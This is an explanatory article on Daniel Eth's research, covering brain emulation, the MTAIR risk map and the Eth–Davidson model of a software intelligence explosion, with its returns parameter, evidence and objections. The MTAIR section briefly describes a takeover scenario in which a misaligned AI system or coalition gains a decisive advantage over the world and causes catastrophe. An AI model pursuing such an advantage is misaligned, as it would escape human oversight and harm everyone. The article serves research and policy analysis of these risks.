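# Daniel Eth on software intelligence explosions and AI policy

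## Daniel Eth's career and research before 2025

Daniel Eth is an AI governance researcher, formerly at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who mainly studies how fast AI could improve once AI systems do the work of AI researchers. Eth's best-known work is a March 2025 paper with Tom Davidson on whether that kind of automation would set off runaway progress in software alone. Eth also comments on AI policy on X as daniel_271828. Eth's earliest papers covered how scientists might record from a living brain, whether a computer could run a copy of one, and whether such a copy would be a safer first form of human-level AI than a program written from scratch.

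### Basic concepts

An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast, accelerating AI progress in which AI systems do the improving. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He reasoned that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design an even better one. His argument is a reason to expect a feedback loop, but it doesn't establish how strong the loop would be. If each improvement is much harder to find than the one before, progress may slow even with cleverer machines doing the research.

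Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. People describe it as fast or slow, smooth or sudden, but they do not always mean the same thing by those words, and the LessWrong post *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* collects the different usages. They also disagree about when takeoff starts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, measured it from human-level AI to superintelligence. Davidson, in a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, concentrated on an earlier period, from AI that is below human level but already hugely influential up to human-level AI. A takeoff could therefore be slow by Davidson's definition and fast by Bostrom's.

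High-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, is AI that matches human workers across nearly all economically relevant tasks. Eth and colleagues preferred this term to "artificial general intelligence" because they thought the more familiar name carries assumptions about what intelligence is. Under their definition, a large set of specialised systems could qualify collectively even if no single system did.

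### Career

*On the Technology Prospects and Investment Opportunities for Scalable Neuroscience* (Dean, Ahanonu and colleagues, 2013), a technical report on tools for neuroscience, is the first document to give Eth's affiliation. It lists Eth under Stanford University and credits Eth with the appendix on hybrids of biology and nanotechnology. The report sorts methods of recording brain activity by how soon they might work: improved imaging within one or two years, methods from synthetic biology within two to five, and nanoscale devices inside brain tissue within five to ten. Those devices faced severe obstacles. A chip the size of a cell would have to run on less than 10 nanowatts or its waste heat might damage surrounding cells, most chip materials are toxic to cells, and nobody knew how to get data out of the brain from billions of such devices at once.

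By August 2017, Eth was in Yale's Department of Applied Physics, the affiliation listed for Eth on a paper about routes to human-level AI. By 2021, Eth was at the Future of Humanity Institute, which funded Eth's part in a project to map arguments about AI risk. Eth then worked on automated AI research and developed a tie to Forethought, a research organisation. Forethought lists one article by Eth, the 2025 paper with Davidson, which Open Philanthropy funded. It gives no job title for Eth, and the article does not make Eth a member of its staff.

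### Whole brain emulation by 2063

Whole brain emulation means running a detailed model of a particular human brain on a computer, with that person's memories and skills intact. Eth, Foust and Whale (2014), in *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, asked whether anyone would achieve it by 2063, fifty years after they wrote. They divided the task into four technologies:

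- a scanner that captures the brain in enough detail;
- a method of turning the scanner's data into a working model;
- a computer powerful enough to run that model;
- a simulated body and surroundings for the emulated mind.

A shortfall in any of the four would be enough to stop the project.

Eth and colleagues were most uncertain about whether engineers would develop tiny probes that can gather data inside a living brain, the sort of device the Stanford report had put five to ten years away, and whether the culture around emulation would become cooperative or competitive. They drew four scenarios from these uncertainties and judged the most likely to be one in which emulation arrives and people use it for "moderately cooperative ends".

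The scenario judged most likely of the four could still have a probability well below one half, and it depends on both a guess about engineering and a guess about culture. The paper's list of requirements is probably more durable, and most of those requirements reappeared in Eth's later work.

### Which route to human-level AI should come first?

After considering whether emulation would happen, Eth turned to whether it should happen first in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The paper compares three routes to human-level AI. Programmers could devise the algorithms from scratch, as in most machine learning. They could build what Eth calls a neuromorphic system, which borrows some features of the brain's architecture. Or they could emulate a particular person's brain.

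Bostrom had argued that neuromorphic AI is the least safe of these. It would be messier than AI designed from scratch, and so harder to align with human values. It would also lack the compassion and other values that an emulation would inherit from the person whose brain was scanned. Eth accepted this argument and drew it as a J-shaped curve. As a design comes closer to the human brain, expected safety first falls because the system gets messier, then climbs steeply because a close enough copy has human values. The curve illustrates the argument and is not based on data.

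Eth disagreed with Bostrom about whether brain emulation or AI from scratch should come first. Bostrom leaned towards AI from scratch because he thought it would end up the most powerful kind either way. If emulation came first, he argued, humanity would face two dangerous transitions instead of one. Eth agreed that the later transition would be the main danger but replied that emulations could make it safer. People would presumably choose to upload those they thought unusually able and ethical. With enough hardware, these emulations could think far faster than biological humans (the economist Robin Hanson had suggested about 1,000 times faster), which would give them much more time to think about the alignment problem. Psychologists and psychiatrists also already know something about detecting antisocial tendencies in human minds, while nobody has equivalent knowledge of alien minds.

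Eth also thought that an emulation would be slow to improve itself, because the brain's messy architecture limits how quickly anyone could upgrade it. He thought AI built from scratch would not have this limit and might rewrite its own code and undergo a very fast intelligence explosion. His later work focuses on this possibility, which the paper covers in one paragraph of informal reasoning.

Eth partly concedes a weakness in the case for emulation. If market forces decide whom to upload, as in Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, firms will copy the most profitable workers and may not consider how ethical they are. Hanson's world is also more competitive than the present one, which could intensify the race to build AI from scratch and tempt developers to skip safeguards.

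A further danger is that research towards emulation could produce neuromorphic AI first. Eth held that emulation almost certainly needs nanoscale probes, because much of the brain's information processing happens inside cells and synapses. Electron microscopes destroy the tissue, so they show its structure but not its activity. MRI is too coarse, and the patch clamp, an electrical technique, follows only a few neurons at a time. Neuromorphic AI can rely on general principles and may not need such detail, so better probes should help emulation more than they help neuromorphic AI. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom had disagreed that emulation needs such probes. They thought that automated destructive scanning, combined with laboratory experiments on neurons, could be enough.

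Probes would also help neuromorphic AI gain on AI from scratch, which seems to count against them. Eth answers that emulation and neuromorphic AI draw on similar science and so would probably arrive close together, while AI from scratch might arrive much earlier or much later than either. To illustrate with invented numbers, a five-year push can reverse a three-year gap between emulation and neuromorphic AI, but not a twenty-year gap between neuromorphic AI and AI from scratch. This argument matters only if the brain-based routes are ahead, since if AI from scratch leads by twenty years, neither of the others comes first.

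This is roughly what has happened. Large language models, which belong to the from-scratch route, now lead by a wide margin, and nanoscale probes no longer seem likely to change which kind of human-level AI arrives first.

In advice that does not depend on the brain, Eth also recommended speeding up protective technologies, such as AI safety research, over trying to slow down risky ones. He argued that fewer people work on protective technologies, so one more person makes a bigger difference there. Vested interests would resist a slowdown, and if cautious researchers did hold back, they would leave the field to incautious ones. Calls for a slowdown might also lead researchers to dismiss all talk of safety as alarmism.

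### MTAIR: mapping the disagreements

Eth's next large project was Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR), which aimed to map the assumptions behind disagreements about catastrophic risk from AI. It built on a 2019 diagram by the researchers Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. Eth led the project with David Manheim and Aryeh Englander, and was in charge of fitting its separately written parts together.

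Each node in the map stands for a hypothesis or a quantity, such as the year in which HLMI arrives. An arrow from one node to another means that learning about the first should change one's estimate of the second, whether or not the first causes the second. In one case the arrow runs from effect to cause. Having few scientific breakthroughs left to make would bring HLMI sooner, so if HLMI is coming soon, that is evidence that few remain. The arrows eventually lead to nodes for catastrophe. The team built the map in Analytica, a modelling program, and planned to add experts' probabilities later. The software could then sample the uncertain inputs many times and count how often each outcome followed.

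The team published the map as a series of posts in 2021. According to David Manheim's index to the series, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (2021), Eth alone wrote the post on paths to HLMI, and Sammy Martin and Eth wrote the one on takeoff. Issa Rice and Martin wrote the post on analogies and general priors, so Eth's connection to it is that he integrated the parts.

#### Paths to high-level machine intelligence

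*Paths To High-Level Machine Intelligence* (2021) is about when HLMI might arrive and by what route. Eth combined three ways of estimating the date: a detailed model of specific routes, comparisons with other historical developments, and extrapolation from progress in automation and in AI's subfields.

The model of routes has seven branches. Deep learning with ordinary improvements is one; others include simulated evolution, hybrids of statistical and symbolic methods, neuromorphic AI and whole brain emulation. A route succeeds once both its hardware and its software are ready, and HLMI arrives when the first route succeeds. If H is the year in which a route's hardware is ready and S the year in which its software is ready, then

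arrival of HLMI = the minimum, over all routes, of max(H, S).

The hardware side compares the compute a project can buy (its budget divided by the price of compute) with the compute it needs. Estimates of the compute needed use five reference points, four of them adapted from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The low-end estimate starts with the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, then scales it up because evolution has already done some of the training. A far larger estimate is based on all the computation in the evolution of animals with nervous systems.

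Eth pointed out that the formula is prone to two errors. It takes the earliest of several uncertain dates, which tends to make the answer too early, and the later of two uncertain requirements, which tends to make it too late. Eth did not know which error was larger and corrected for neither.

The comparison with history uses a simple rule. If people have pursued a goal for Y years without success, the chance of success in the next year is

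P = 1 / (Y + m),

where m reflects how long such goals usually take. As an illustration Eth took three ambitious projects, nuclear energy, the internet and a cure for cancer, and counted two successes in about 88 years of combined effort, or 2.3% a year. That makes m about 44. Counting AI research from 1956 gives Y = 66 for 2022, and so a chance of about 0.9% that HLMI would arrive in that year. Eth treated the sample as dubious, and with three projects in it the result could hardly be firm. A different comparison, with the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, gave about 0.3%.

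Emulation, the focus of Eth's earlier work, is now one of seven branches. It still has its old requirements, including scanning technology and a simulated body, along with a new node for legal and social barriers.

#### Takeoff speeds and discontinuities

In *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (2021), Martin and Eth mapped what happens around and after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They distinguished discontinuities from intelligence explosions, which people often confuse. A discontinuity is a very large and sudden jump in capability that does not come from self-improvement. Brain emulation is the clearest candidate, since an emulation that is 99% complete presumably has far less than 99% of a brain's abilities. An intelligence explosion needs a feedback loop and can begin after a period of slower growth.

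The separation lets them compare well-known positions. The table gives their reading of the views of Hanson, the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, and a generic sceptic.

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Discontinuity around HLMI | Yes | No | No | No |
| Economic growth after HLMI | Roughly hyperbolic, with no significant doublings on the way | Roughly hyperbolic, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | Doubles in weeks to months | Doubles in years or longer |
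| Capability spread over many systems | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that an intelligence explosion will come, though people often treat them as opposites on takeoff. They differ on whether a sudden jump will come too, and on whether one project will end up far ahead. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, later reused one of the post's graphs to illustrate fast takeoff.

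#### One chain from start to end

One line of reasoning connects the posts, starting with human evolution. Intelligence seems to have risen much faster among hominins, the human branch of the family tree, than among earlier primates. If selection for intelligence was not much stronger in hominins than before, then about the same selection pressure produced faster gains. This suggests that improvements were not becoming sharply harder to find near the human level.

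Rice and Martin treated this as one piece of evidence among several, alongside evidence from machine learning, human culture, the history of AI and the brain. They combined the pieces with a naive Bayes classifier, a standard statistical method. In terms of odds, it works like this:

odds(easy, given the claims) = prior odds(easy) × [P(claim 1 if easy) / P(claim 1 if hard)] × [P(claim 2 if easy) / P(claim 2 if hard)] × …

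Here "easy" means that improvements in intelligence are easy to find, and "hard" means that they are not. The ratios express how relevant each claim is to AI. If a reader is quite sure about hominin evolution but thinks it has no bearing on software, the ratio is 1 and the claim has no effect. The method is "naive" because it treats the claims as independent, although evidence about human evolution is almost certainly not independent of evidence about the human brain.

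The result feeds into the takeoff post. Once HLMI exists, Martin and Eth expect a software-driven explosion if three conditions hold:

- improvements in intelligence do not become harder at an exponential or faster rate;
- no ceiling on intelligence or its practical uses lies just above the human level;
- further progress waits mainly on intelligence, and not on physical processes that nobody can speed up.

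More capable AI then does better AI research, which produces more capable AI. Economic growth becomes roughly hyperbolic, with each doubling taking less time than the last. A project with a small lead may widen it faster than its rivals can copy its methods, which makes it more likely that only a few actors will control HLMI. At the end of the map, a misaligned system or a coalition gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world and causes an existential catastrophe. This can happen only if attempts to align AI in advance and to correct it along the way also fail.

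If one of the three conditions fails, an explosion could still come through hardware, with AI systems designing chips that run more AI systems. If that fails too, the economy in the map settles into a new but steady rate of growth. The map's starting estimate, based only on the speed-ups at the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, is that the economy would then double in days to weeks. Martin and Eth meant to adjust this estimate for how hard further improvements prove to be.

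#### Limits of the map

The project's quantitative work lagged well behind its diagrams. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the summary report, presents the software as an initial implementation that can take in probability estimates. The difficulty extends beyond MTAIR. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still describes both the structure of catastrophic scenarios and the values of their key parameters as contested, so experts may disagree about how to draw the diagrams before they estimate any values.

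Eth noted in the posts that the map has no cycles, so it handles feedback loops badly. For example, it leaves out the effect of AI short of HLMI on economic growth, which would in turn affect AI budgets. Martin and Eth put intelligence, capability and economic usefulness on one scale, though they acknowledged that no such scale exists. A model that goes from 99% to 99.9% on a language test might show no jump in accuracy but an enormous jump in what it can do for a business.

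They also left out the possibility that hardware and software feedback loops are each too weak to cause an explosion alone but strong enough together. They identified the third condition, whether physical processes hold progress back, as a major point of disagreement that needed more detail than the map gave it. In AI research, an obvious possible bottleneck is the time and compute that experiments need, a problem Eth returned to with Davidson in 2025.

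## The model of a software intelligence explosion

In the MTAIR map, an intelligence explosion depends partly on how quickly improvements in intelligence become harder to find. The team judged this from human evolution and other loose analogies. Eth and Davidson put the same question in terms of one number, r, in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Researchers can try to estimate r from historical data.

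The model starts with AI Systems for AI R&D Automation (ASARA), meaning AI that can do every task in AI research and development, and so could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. ASARA is a narrower milestone than HLMI because it does not require AI to do jobs outside AI research and development.

A software intelligence explosion is an intelligence explosion driven by improvements in software alone, with the amount of computer hardware held constant. Eth and Davidson define software broadly to include algorithms, model architectures, training data and methods, and the prompts and tools that people build around a finished model. The explosion they describe requires only ordinary improvements that feed back into research, not a sudden jump in capability.

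### Why hold hardware constant?

Sceptics often argue that chip design and manufacturing are too slow to support an intelligence explosion. The model holds hardware fixed to test whether software can sustain the feedback loop alone. If it can, that objection fails. In practice, companies would presumably keep adding chips after ASARA, so Eth and Davidson think an intelligence explosion of some kind is more likely than their analysis of software suggests. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* describes two further loops, in which AI designs better chips and AI-run factories build more of them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, later modelled several linked areas of research together. In their simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere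 led to runaway growth within six years.

The assumption also matters for regulation. Many proposals use compute as a proxy for danger, for example by requiring safety tests for any model trained with more than a set amount. This works as long as a given amount of compute produces roughly the same capability from one year to the next. After five doublings of training efficiency, a developer could match an old model with 1/32 of the compute, so a dangerous model could fall well below the threshold. Eth and Davidson think compute rules are still a useful foundation, but that governments would have to extend them.

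### How automation multiplies research labour

Training a frontier model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so once training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that enough compute to train a frontier model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. They expected this number to reach many millions within a few years, because it rises as models get larger. By their rough count, perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide were doing AI software research, and most were not working on the most advanced systems.

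Ten million copies of an early ASARA system might do the work of only a few thousand human experts, because each copy might need to think for thousands of seconds to produce what an expert produces in one. Eth and Davidson reply that efficiency gains would soon reduce the thinking time needed. They also expect that AI that only just matches people at the hardest research tasks will be much better than people at many others. Human researchers could concentrate on whatever AI does worst. If AI handled 95% of tasks, people could put 20 times as much effort into each remaining task.

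Eth and Davidson estimated that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months, and guessed that ASARA might cut this to a month or two. The model concerns whether later doublings would come faster or slower than the first, and doesn't depend on this rough guess.

### The toy model

Eth and Davidson illustrate the problem with a simplified world in which all AI progress consists of writing papers. Every AI researcher is identical and writes one paper a month, and none ever gets better at research. Papers only reduce the compute needed to run each researcher, so each doubling of efficiency lets the same hardware run twice as many.

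The model starts with one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, or two months. There are then two researchers, who would complete the second doubling in three months if it takes six papers, or in a month and a half if it takes three.

| | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers at work | 1 | 2 | 4 |
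| Papers triple each time | 2 papers, 2 months | 6 papers, 3 months | 18 papers, 4.5 months |
| Papers double each time | 2 papers, 2 months | 4 papers, 2 months | 8 papers, 2 months |
| Papers grow by half each time | 2 papers, 2 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months | 4.5 papers, 1.125 months |

Ideas get harder to find in all three cases. When the papers needed triple, they outrun the workforce and each doubling takes 50% longer than the last, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle. When the papers needed grow by only half, the workforce outruns them and each doubling takes 75% as long as the last. The total time for all the doublings is then

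2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … = 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months.

Taken literally, this means infinitely many doublings within eight months. Nobody expects that, and the authors assume that physical limits would eventually slow progress. But the sum shows how a process with steadily diminishing returns can still accelerate.

### Returns to software research

Outside the toy model, r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research effort ever put into it. If C is that cumulative effort and S is the level of software, then

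S = k × C^r,

where k is a constant. Doubling S requires C to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. Since AI does the research, the workforce has also doubled in the meantime. The ratio of one doubling time to the previous one is therefore

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

When r = 1, the ratio equals 1 and software grows exponentially. Doublings get slower if r is below 1, because the exponent is then positive, and faster if r is above 1, because the exponent is then negative. In the toy model, r is about 0.63 if papers triple and about 1.7 if they grow by half.

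Eth and Davidson work through two values of r, assuming the first doubling after ASARA takes a month. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. After the first 30 days, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, for roughly 30-fold growth in a bit under a year. With r = 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If r never fell, the whole infinite series of doublings would take about 81 days.

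A fizzle, then, could still be fast. The authors estimated very roughly that the capacity of leading AI systems was growing 64-fold a year from better software and more compute combined, and they considered 30-fold growth from software alone broadly comparable. A fizzle would also come when AI could already automate its own development. The authors warn that anyone planning to pause AI progress around that time by freezing hardware should still expect about a year of rapid improvement.

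Whether r is above or below 1 affects growth more in the long run than over a single year. Starting from the same one-month doubling time, the formula gives about 400-fold growth in the first year for r = 0.9 and about 4,000-fold for r = 1. Society would have trouble with either. This matters because the authors' best guess for r with hardware fixed, 0.5 to 2, includes values above and below 1.

An r of exactly 1 would be a strange coincidence, but Eth and Davidson suggest people might keep growth near that path. Governments could add barriers when progress seemed too fast and remove them when it seemed too slow, much as they did with restrictions during the COVID pandemic.

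### Why r takes this form

The model assumes that every doubling of cumulative research brings the same number of software doublings. In an appendix, Eth and Davidson argue for this partly from theory. Researchers find the easier ideas first, so steady progress requires growing effort. Each idea tends to improve software by a percentage rather than a fixed amount, so ideas found at a steady rate produce exponential growth. And if a field contains many separate problems whose difficulty varies by orders of magnitude, its output should rise with the logarithm of the effort put in.

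They also point to experience curves. In industries from aircraft to shipbuilding, the cost of an item falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. This has held for decades for transistors and solar panels. The analogy is imperfect because experience curves track production, and many of the gains come from workers learning on the job. But research spending on transistors and solar panels also grew exponentially, which makes those two cases somewhat closer to AI.

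The third source is semi-endogenous growth theory, a branch of economics in which growth comes from research but ideas get harder to find. It explains why economic growth stayed roughly constant through the twentieth century while the number of researchers rose exponentially. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by a research group that studies AI trends, applies the theory's standard equation, from the economist Charles Jones, to software:

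(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ.

Here A is the efficiency of software, E is current research effort and θ is a constant. The larger β is, the faster ideas get harder to find. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the speed of progress, because they duplicate some of each other's work. Once AI does all the research on fixed hardware, E is proportional to A, and the growth rate of software is proportional to A^(λ − β). Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. Epoch AI defines r as λ/β, so the threshold is again r = 1.

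Eth and Davidson acknowledge that most of this support is indirect. Any two quantities that grow exponentially will fit a formula like theirs, whatever the connection between them. If increasing compute drove much of the past progress in software, the formula would fit the historical data just as well, but the resulting r would be wrong for a world with fixed hardware. Eth and Davidson think their formula is substantially more plausible than the main alternatives, but they also list it among the likelier places where a mistaken assumption could overturn their whole analysis.

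### Testing the assumptions

#### One number for all software gains

Some improvements let a model do the same work with less compute, and others let it do things that no earlier model could. Eth and Davidson put both on one scale by defining a capability gain as a doubling of software if it adds as much research output as running twice as many copies. This makes the mathematics work, but it leaves unknown how many extra copies a given capability gain is worth. They admit that the unit is less clear before ASARA exists, and all the available data come from that period. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that unlimited copies of GPT-2, an early and weak language model, would probably change very little.

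Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, replaces the single scale with two measures. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. In this model AI never quite automates every task. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people eventually hold research back, and if only capability improves, the same compute has to cover more and more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and an explosion requires both to exceed 1. Fast progress in one cannot make up for slow progress in the other, so a combined r above 1 could be misleading. In Tadepalli's simulations, efficiency has the lower r 80% of the time.

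This is a serious challenge to the single r, though it applies most directly to the period before full automation. Eth and Davidson start their analysis after full automation, when people no longer do any tasks that could delay research. Even then, a fixed stock of chips also has to run experiments, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that an explosion depends on whether research labour can substitute for that compute.

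#### No loss from working in parallel

The paper's growth curves leave out duplicated work. Epoch AI's equation includes it through λ, which makes the ratio of successive doubling times 2^(λ(1/r − 1)). The dividing line between accelerating and slowing growth stays at r = 1, but for a given r, growth speeds up or slows down more gently. With r = 3 and λ = 0.5, each doubling takes 79% as long as the last instead of 63%, and the infinite series of doublings takes nearly five months instead of under three.

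A constant λ still implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026) finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. However many engineers join a robot factory, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. The amount of research effort that people or AI can usefully apply at once is limited, and raising that limit takes research too. If the limit rises as fast as the workforce grows, the usual result holds. If it rises more slowly, an explosion may take longer, or automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely. On this view, an r above 1 is necessary for an explosion but does not guarantee one.

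Eth and Davidson's partial answer is that AI should be easier to coordinate than people. A system could work out a research plan and then copy itself, so that every copy started with the same understanding of the plan. Trammell agrees that switching from human to AI researchers could greatly increase how many can work together, but a one-time increase does not keep raising the limit.

#### Smooth progress

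The model treats software as improving continuously, although real improvements arrive in steps. Eth and Davidson list this among many simplifying assumptions and warn that their analysis will certainly be wrong in small ways and may be wrong in broad outline. The steps probably make little difference in a fizzle, but they matter more in an explosion. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) examines several such models, including Eth and Davidson's, and focuses on how long each round of the feedback loop takes. If that time has a fixed minimum, capability cannot go to infinity by a finite date, no matter how much each round adds. The time per round would have to shrink rapidly towards zero, so it matters how far developers could shorten training runs.

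Ord also shows that the prediction of infinite growth in finite time depends partly on the choice of equation. In models where the rate of progress is proportional to a power of A, all growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. If the rate is proportional to A × log(A) instead, growth is still faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. This weakens the eight-month sum as a picture of what would happen, but it does much less to weaken the prediction of acceleration, which is the part that matters for policy.

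#### A constant r

No technology improves forever, so r has to fall to zero by the time software reaches its physical limits. Eth and Davidson think those limits may be far away, based on a comparison of AI training with human learning. A brain performs perhaps 10^15 operations a second and takes about 10^9 seconds to reach productive adulthood, or around 10^24 operations in total. The largest AI training runs in early 2025 used close to 10^26, and Eth and Davidson expected ASARA to need substantially more. If the brain estimates are roughly right, training could become at least a hundred times more efficient before it even matched human learning.

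Forethought notes that even if the limit is distant, r may not stay constant, and progress could slow long before reaching it. An explosion could therefore begin with r above 1 and end when r drops below 1, after a few doublings or a great many. Eth and Davidson infer that an explosion is more likely if ASARA arrives early, because researchers would have used up fewer of the easy improvements by then.

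## The evidence on research returns and the main objections

Software progress accelerates after ASARA only if r, the returns to software research, is above 1. Estimating r from history requires knowing how fast software improved and how fast research effort grew. If both grew steadily, r is roughly the doubling time of research effort divided by the doubling time of software.

### How fast AI software improves

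Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months, meaning that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves in that time. Their figure is about midway between two estimates for large language models. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to train a model to a given standard halved about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This probably understates software progress because it leaves out gains made after the main training run, such as those from fine-tuning and better prompts. An informal analysis of prices found that the cost of running a model of a given quality had halved about every 3.6 months since November 2021. This probably overstates software progress because cheaper chips and thinner profit margins also lower prices.

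Neither figure fully accounts for new abilities. ChatGPT was much better at conversation than GPT-3.5, the model it was built on, but nobody has a good way to measure the difference. Eth and Davidson think these gains matter more than efficiency gains, so they expect software as a whole to be improving faster than the six-month figure implies.

They use existing estimates of r from other fields rather than comparing this figure with growth in the number of language-model researchers. For language models, they mention only a preliminary internal analysis at Epoch AI that put r at least as high as for image recognition.

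### Estimating r from other fields

Most of the values in the table come from *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods by Epoch AI researchers Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho. Eth and Davidson added the last row.

| Field | Central estimate of r | 5th to 95th percentile | Measure of research effort | Measure of software progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | Authors of papers | Efficiency doubled every 9 months, 2012–2022 |
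| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 | Authors of papers | Doubled every 11 months, 2015–2019 |
| Boolean satisfiability | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 | Authors of papers | Doubled every 2 years, 1997–2018 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 | Authors of papers | Doubled every 6.3 years, 1998–2018 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Standard error of 0.15 | Tests run per day | 255 measurements of playing strength |
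| Algorithms in general | About 4 | None given | US programming jobs and computer science degrees | Median gain of 28% a year |

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. Boolean satisfiability solvers work out whether a logical formula can be true, and linear programming finds the best solution to certain planning problems. Computer vision is the closest match to today's leading AI because it relies on deep learning and its estimate concerns compute. The reinforcement learning estimate concerns the amount of training data, and the other fields mostly don't use deep learning.

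Chess has by far the best data. Stockfish is an open-source chess engine whose developers test proposed changes on a shared platform. Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests per day to measure research effort, and converted each gain in the engine's rating into the speed-up that would have produced it. Their best estimate of research returns was 0.825. The data could not rule out a value above 1, but the field with the best data has the lowest central estimate, which weakens the case for an explosion.

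For each of the four fields they measured, the researchers had only one overall rate of software progress. They combined it with a deliberately vague starting assumption, under which r had a 90% chance of lying between about 0.03 and 37. That one observation narrowed the range a great deal, but it can't be used to test whether the underlying equation fits the field. The evidence for the satisfiability figure is especially thin. Its two-year doubling time comes from a paper's remark that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, combined with the two-year doubling of Moore's law.

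The value of 4 for algorithms in general has even weaker support. Eth and Davidson got it by dividing 28% annual progress by roughly 7% annual growth in jobs and degrees. Erdil and colleagues tried the same kind of division on chess and got 2.4, about three times their more careful estimate. The 28% is also a median, and nearly half of the algorithm families in the underlying study had hardly improved, so a slightly different selection could have pulled it close to zero. Eth and Davidson advise particular caution about the value of 4.

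Counting authors has problems that better statistics would not fix. It treats a first-year student and a leading researcher as equal, and it ignores the growing compute that researchers had for experiments. People may also move into a field because it is already progressing quickly, which would make it harder to tell how much of the progress they caused. When Erdil and colleagues applied their methods to US productivity, they could not rule out that the number of researchers had no influence on it. In chess they found evidence of an influence, though they called it weak.

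Another problem is that the computer vision estimate concerns the efficiency of training a system, while the feedback loop depends largely on how many copies a company can run. Eth and Davidson answer that training and running efficiency have improved at similar rates. OpenAI's image recognition data support this for that field, with doubling times of 16 months for training efficiency and 15 for running efficiency.

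### From the data to a probability

Eth and Davidson then adjust r upwards twice. Gains made after the main training run multiply the gains from better training, which they think could raise r by up to a factor of two. They support this with an informal estimate from the AI company Anthropic that the two kinds of progress were about equally fast, at 3-fold and 2.8-fold a year. They think new capabilities might plausibly double r again, but they have no measurement of this. Their best guess for r becomes 1 to 4. This range reflects a judgement about all the evidence, since applying both doublings to the computer vision estimate alone would give 5.6.

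They next roughly halve the range, to 0.5–2, because researchers in the historical data got more compute every year and AI systems doing research on fixed hardware would not. No data determine the size of this cut. In a footnote, they put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60% if hardware stayed constant and people did not prevent it. They were reluctant to publish a number because readers might anchor on it.

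The starting values come from historical data, but nearly everything after them rests on judgement. The final range runs from half to twice the threshold, so a probability near one half is about what one would expect. The estimate is a good reason not to dismiss the possibility of an explosion, but it gives little reason to prefer a probability of 60% to one of 30%.

### Do experiments need more compute?

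The cut for fixed hardware reflects the most serious objection, which is that AI research depends on experiments, and a million brilliant researchers may achieve little if they are all waiting for the same chips.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. If a company can train a model of a given ability with half the compute, it can run twice as many experiments at that level. Researchers can also learn from small runs. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Abundant AI labour could catch bugs before an experiment starts, choose experiments more carefully and stop them once the result is clear. Work on prompts and on the tools around a model needs few large experiments. Eth and Davidson accept that these workarounds could still slow progress and lower r substantially.

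Epoch AI had put the objection in economic terms, and Davidson answered it in April 2025 in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The argument uses a standard production formula:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute, L is research labour, α is the weight on compute, and ρ measures how well labour can replace compute. If ρ is negative, progress has a maximum speed however much labour a company adds. With α at one half and today's compute and pace both set to 1, that maximum is 2^(1/|ρ|). Epoch AI pointed to a study of US manufacturing that implies a ρ of about −0.4, which would cap software progress at about six times its current speed. Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the cap between about 2 and 100 times the current speed.

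Davidson gives several reasons to doubt that these figures carry over to AI research:

- The studies typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, while an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude.
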